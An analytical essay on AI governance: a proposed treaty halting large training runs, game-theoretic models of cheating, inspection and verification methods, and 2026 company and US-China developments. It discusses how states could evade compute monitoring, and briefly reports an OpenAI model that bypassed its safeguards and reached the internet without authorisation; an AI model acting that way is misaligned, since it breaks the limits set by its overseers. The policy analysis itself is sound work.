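*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four courses the world might take. In the first, countries build the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments monitor and stop AI development, which the paper calls an Off Switch, and later use them to impose a halt. In the second, the US government races to dominate AI through a national project. In the third, companies carry on with little regulation, and in the fourth, countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage.

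| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of two people who already favoured a halt. They admit that a halt would be hard to achieve, would delay AI's benefits, and isn't a complete strategy, because somebody must eventually decide when development can resume. Their distinction between building the Off Switch and using it is still helpful, because a government that puts the risk of doom at 1 percent has little reason to halt AI but might pay for the ability to do so in case its estimate rises. The monitoring needed for this would also help it keep dangerous systems away from terrorists.

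The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 shows what a halt might involve. Countries would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train another model on that scale, although people could go on using existing ones. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and because better methods will produce more capable systems with the same number of operations.

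To enforce these limits, the countries would find existing AI chips, track new ones as they left the factory, and move nearly all of them into monitored buildings. Nobody could keep more computing power outside those buildings than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would hardly affect ordinary computer owners. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or makes monitoring less reliable.

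The United States and China would start as the only members of the council in charge, and each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other. They would pressure countries that stayed out, first by withholding chips and imposing sanctions, and if necessary by disrupting their projects. Scher and colleagues think the power to disrupt projects is needed because a halt by the two leaders alone would probably last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. The threat of sabotage would therefore remain under a treaty, though the two strongest countries would be on the same side.

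Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI and America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and make some kinds of authoritarian abuse easier. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction too high, and they point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller and less likely disasters.

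### How much cheating a treaty can survive

Signing a treaty is worthwhile if it leaves a country better off than a race would, even if the treaty might fail. Let *u* be the chance that the rival secretly builds AGI and nobody discovers this in time. With the payoffs used so far, a country that signs and keeps its word expects −*u*(1 + 8*q*), while an evenly matched race is worth −9*q*. Signing is therefore better when

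*u* < 9*q* / (1 + 8*q*)

The table also gives the result for a country with an 80 percent chance of winning the race, which has more to lose by signing.

| Risk of doom | Largest acceptable chance of undetected cheating, evenly matched countries | The same for a country with an 80% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | Never acceptable |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 84% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 99.1% |

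A government that puts the risk of extinction at 50 percent should sign a treaty even if it expects the treaty to fail, because a race would probably be fatal anyway. At 10 percent, whether the country in the lead should sign may depend on how good the inspections are. People who object that no treaty with China could be verified well enough are therefore usually also assuming a fairly low risk.

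Each country must also have a reason to keep its own promise. With these payoffs, it has one if the risk is above 10 percent, because building AGI alone is then worse for it than nobody building it. At a 5 percent risk, a country gains 0.5 by cheating successfully. If inspectors catch half of all cheating in time, the penalty must exceed 0.5 to deter it. A treaty therefore needs strong enforcement mainly against governments that think the risk is low.

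### What inspectors could detect

Frontier training is easier to monitor than most computing because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few factories make them. Scher and colleagues would look for hidden chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips to check how they were being used. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking.

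If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, a legal cluster of 16 would reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper one. A single cluster could therefore run small forbidden experiments unnoticed. A government that secretly linked a hundred such clusters could reach the upper threshold in about a week, using hardware that cost some $50 million. Scattered chips work together less efficiently, and each extra site gives informers another chance to expose the project. But a state can easily afford $50 million, so the treaty depends on finding undeclared chips as well as monitoring declared ones.

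Research is much harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the treaty's limits on research, but a few mathematicians can do such work on a whiteboard, without a data centre. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, and expresses doubt that states would accept the monitoring that a halt requires.

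Scher and colleagues claim only that their treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, and they say further progress in AI could make it less effective. They are also assessing their own design. The case for verification is therefore good for large training runs in the next few years but poor for a halt lasting decades. A halt that long would need safety research to succeed before monitoring fails.

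### Building AGI together

Countries that want AGI could pool their efforts in one international project. Nobody would have to cut corners to beat a rival, and each government would know what was being built because its own scientists would be working on it. If the members shared the benefits, no country would need to fear losing the race. The commentator who simulated the American choice put the risk of doom at 2 percent for such a consortium and 10 to 20 percent for the national projects.

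That guess assumes that most of the danger comes from competition. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project because they think nobody knows how to align advanced AI, and an international body would know no more than a company. If careful developers would still face a 94 percent risk, ending the race would not make AGI safe to build.

A joint project also has to be better than not building. Suppose that success would be worth half as much to each member as winning alone, because they share it. With doom still at −9, the project is better than a halt only if its risk is below about 5 percent. Even if success were worth as much to each member as winning alone, the limit would be 10 percent. However, the project is better than a race with a 50 percent risk even if cooperation lowers the risk only slightly. It therefore makes most sense for governments that can't agree to stop, or that have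 already used a halt to solve most of the safety problem.

Trust is harder to establish in a joint project than in a halt. A member could learn all of the project's research, then leave and finish the work alone. The members would also have to decide who could give orders to the project's AI, which would be the most powerful object in the world. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, that no existing institution could house such a project without inviting an attack. Any country outside the project would have to fear that the AI was out of control or that someone else controlled it. Aguirre's objection is weaker if all the nuclear powers belong to the project, but then more governments have to agree on every important decision.

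### Useful AI that stops short of AGI

Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, would rather not build AGI at all. He describes full AGI as "outside the Gates", and wants people to keep those gates closed and develop AI as a set of tools. The dangers he describes are greatest when an AI is extremely capable, highly autonomous and very general at the same time, so developers could leave out at least one of these qualities. For example, they could build a narrow program that designs medicines better than any chemist but can't run a company, or a general assistant that needs a person's approval at every step and so can't carry out a plan of its own.

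Limited AI makes restraint cheaper. If it can provide a share *g* of the benefit of a controlled AGI, with little risk, the break-even risk for a lone decision-maker falls to

*q* = (1 − *g*) × *W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

If doom is nine times as bad as success is good, the break-even risk is 10 percent without limited AI. It falls to 5 percent if limited AI can provide half the benefit of successful AGI, and to 2 percent if it can provide four fifths. So the better limited AI becomes, the lower the risk that justifies not building AGI. Limited AI should particularly interest someone who wants AGI to cure diseases, but it offers much less to someone who wants to dominate a rival or fill the galaxy with life.

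The main difficulty is that people have reasons to remove the limits. Aguirre himself describes how a chief executive could be unable to study each of an AI's recommendations without falling behind competitors that use faster AI. Because the advice is nearly always good, the executive ends up just clicking "yes, go ahead". The AI still formally needs approval, but in practice it is autonomous. An army facing a faster enemy would be under even more pressure. Limited AI also doesn't address some of Aguirre's other worries, such as mass surveillance and unemployment, which people can cause by using obedient systems as intended.

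Another proposal is to favour systems that help defenders more than attackers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that this may be more feasible than restricting AI's capabilities. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about the proposal because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed allowing superintelligence but capping how far it could exceed human intelligence, and raising the cap as safety methods improved. Before moving up a level, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and lose human control. The company suggested measuring intelligence by how accurately a model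 predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate this in different ways, according to the Chinese version of UA.News' article *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. A shared cap would be hard to enforce if rival companies measured it differently.

### What the companies did in 2026

The year's events offer some evidence of whether restraint spreads from one developer to another, and the early evidence was discouraging. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company openly said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

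In September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower progress. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, summarises its proposals: independent evaluators inside every leading company, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expressed support. Agreement among competitors suggests that they recognise a shared problem, but expressing support required nothing of them. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Amodei and Altman of wanting to form a cartel and have regulators police their competitors.

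Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI did pause the training and evaluation of most of its capable models that month, after one of them bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, which suggests that its rivals kept going. OpenAI was responding to its own accident, so the episode shows that a company can withstand the disadvantage of pausing, but not that others will join in.

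On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Because several competitors accepted the same rules together, being careful puts each of them at less of a disadvantage. But the rules don't require anyone to slow down, and no Chinese company signed.

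The clearest case of a company going first came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the delay to safety and security concerns, and Amodei stressed that no incident had forced the decision. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making them safer and more secure, and was transferring more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said smaller research projects, which continued, would make up for some of the delay. He promised to extend the delay if security was still inadequate in January.

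The delay is at least six weeks. If the American lead over China is still about six months, the delay uses up roughly a quarter of that lead, so Anthropic has not yet tested whether it would hold back at the risk of falling behind. Its rivals had not matched the delay when it was announced. OpenAI published its proposal for a cap a few hours later and asked for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones.

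Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. If such a model appeared every four months, the wait would cover about an eighth of the time, and researchers could still use the previous model during it. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days for all leading developers. On the same schedule, that would cover between half and three quarters of the time and do much more to slow the process of AI improving AI.

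Amodei argues that only a law can make everyone comply. Without one, a court might treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as illegal collusion, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. A law would also address Sacks's charge that such an agreement would be a private cartel, though not his suspicion that large companies would write the rules in their own favor. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to go much further by pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence. Either law would bring the US close to the national commission that the participant proposed in 2024.

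### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In May 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that people must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed.

At a second summit, in Washington in September, the leaders agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about dangerous incidents. The White House said this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share, according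 to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not prevent the accident itself.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, shortly before a third meeting in November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned that neither side should have illusions about their differences. Shared testing methods could be a first step towards verification, because governments that measure danger in the same way can at least agree on when a system has exceeded a limit. Each government would still need a way to find out what the other had built.

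After the US and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Bessent added that the understanding would not affect the competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Such a promise does not limit how fast a country can build superintelligence.

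Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi used the meeting to call for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. Tegmark would expect a ruler who values his own power to want something similar. But a country that is behind would also say this if it hoped to slow the country ahead. Beijing could show that it is sincere by limiting its own developers, at some disadvantage to itself. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders wanted regulations.

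Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Chinese officials could easily see the combination of safety talks and tighter controls as what the participant in 2024 warned about, a country that asks for cooperation while trying to stay ahead. In Washington's view, the controls protect the lead that would let the United States pause without being overtaken.

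Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. By the start of December, neither government had publicly promised the other to leave any AI system unbuilt. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
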